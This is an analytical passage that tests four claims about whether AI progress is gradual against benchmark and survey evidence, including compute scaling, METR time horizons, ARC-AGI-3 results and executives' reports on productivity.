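The data best support the first of the four meanings of "continuous", that capability rises smoothly with inputs. Cunningham and colleagues note that scores on Epoch's index have risen almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, across many orders of magnitude. But this holds for averages, and even they jumped when reasoning models arrived. The jump may still fit the claim, because reasoning models used new inputs. Developers began to spend more on training by trial and error and on letting models think for longer before they answer. Still, few people could have predicted the new curve.

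The data contradict the second claim, that progress is slow in calendar time. METR's time horizon rose from minutes to most of a day in three years, and its growth sped up over that period.

The third claim, that AGI has no sharp line, is partly about definitions, and no test score can prove it. But ARC-AGI-3 shows how hard the line is to find. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize still did not call it AGI, because the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world. This is consistent with there being no sharp line, but also with there being one slightly further on.

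Benchmarks can't test the fourth claim, that society feels the effects gradually. Most of the measures that show acceleration concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to improve. Cunningham and colleagues think these narrow skills could accelerate while messier work does not. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, although the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.
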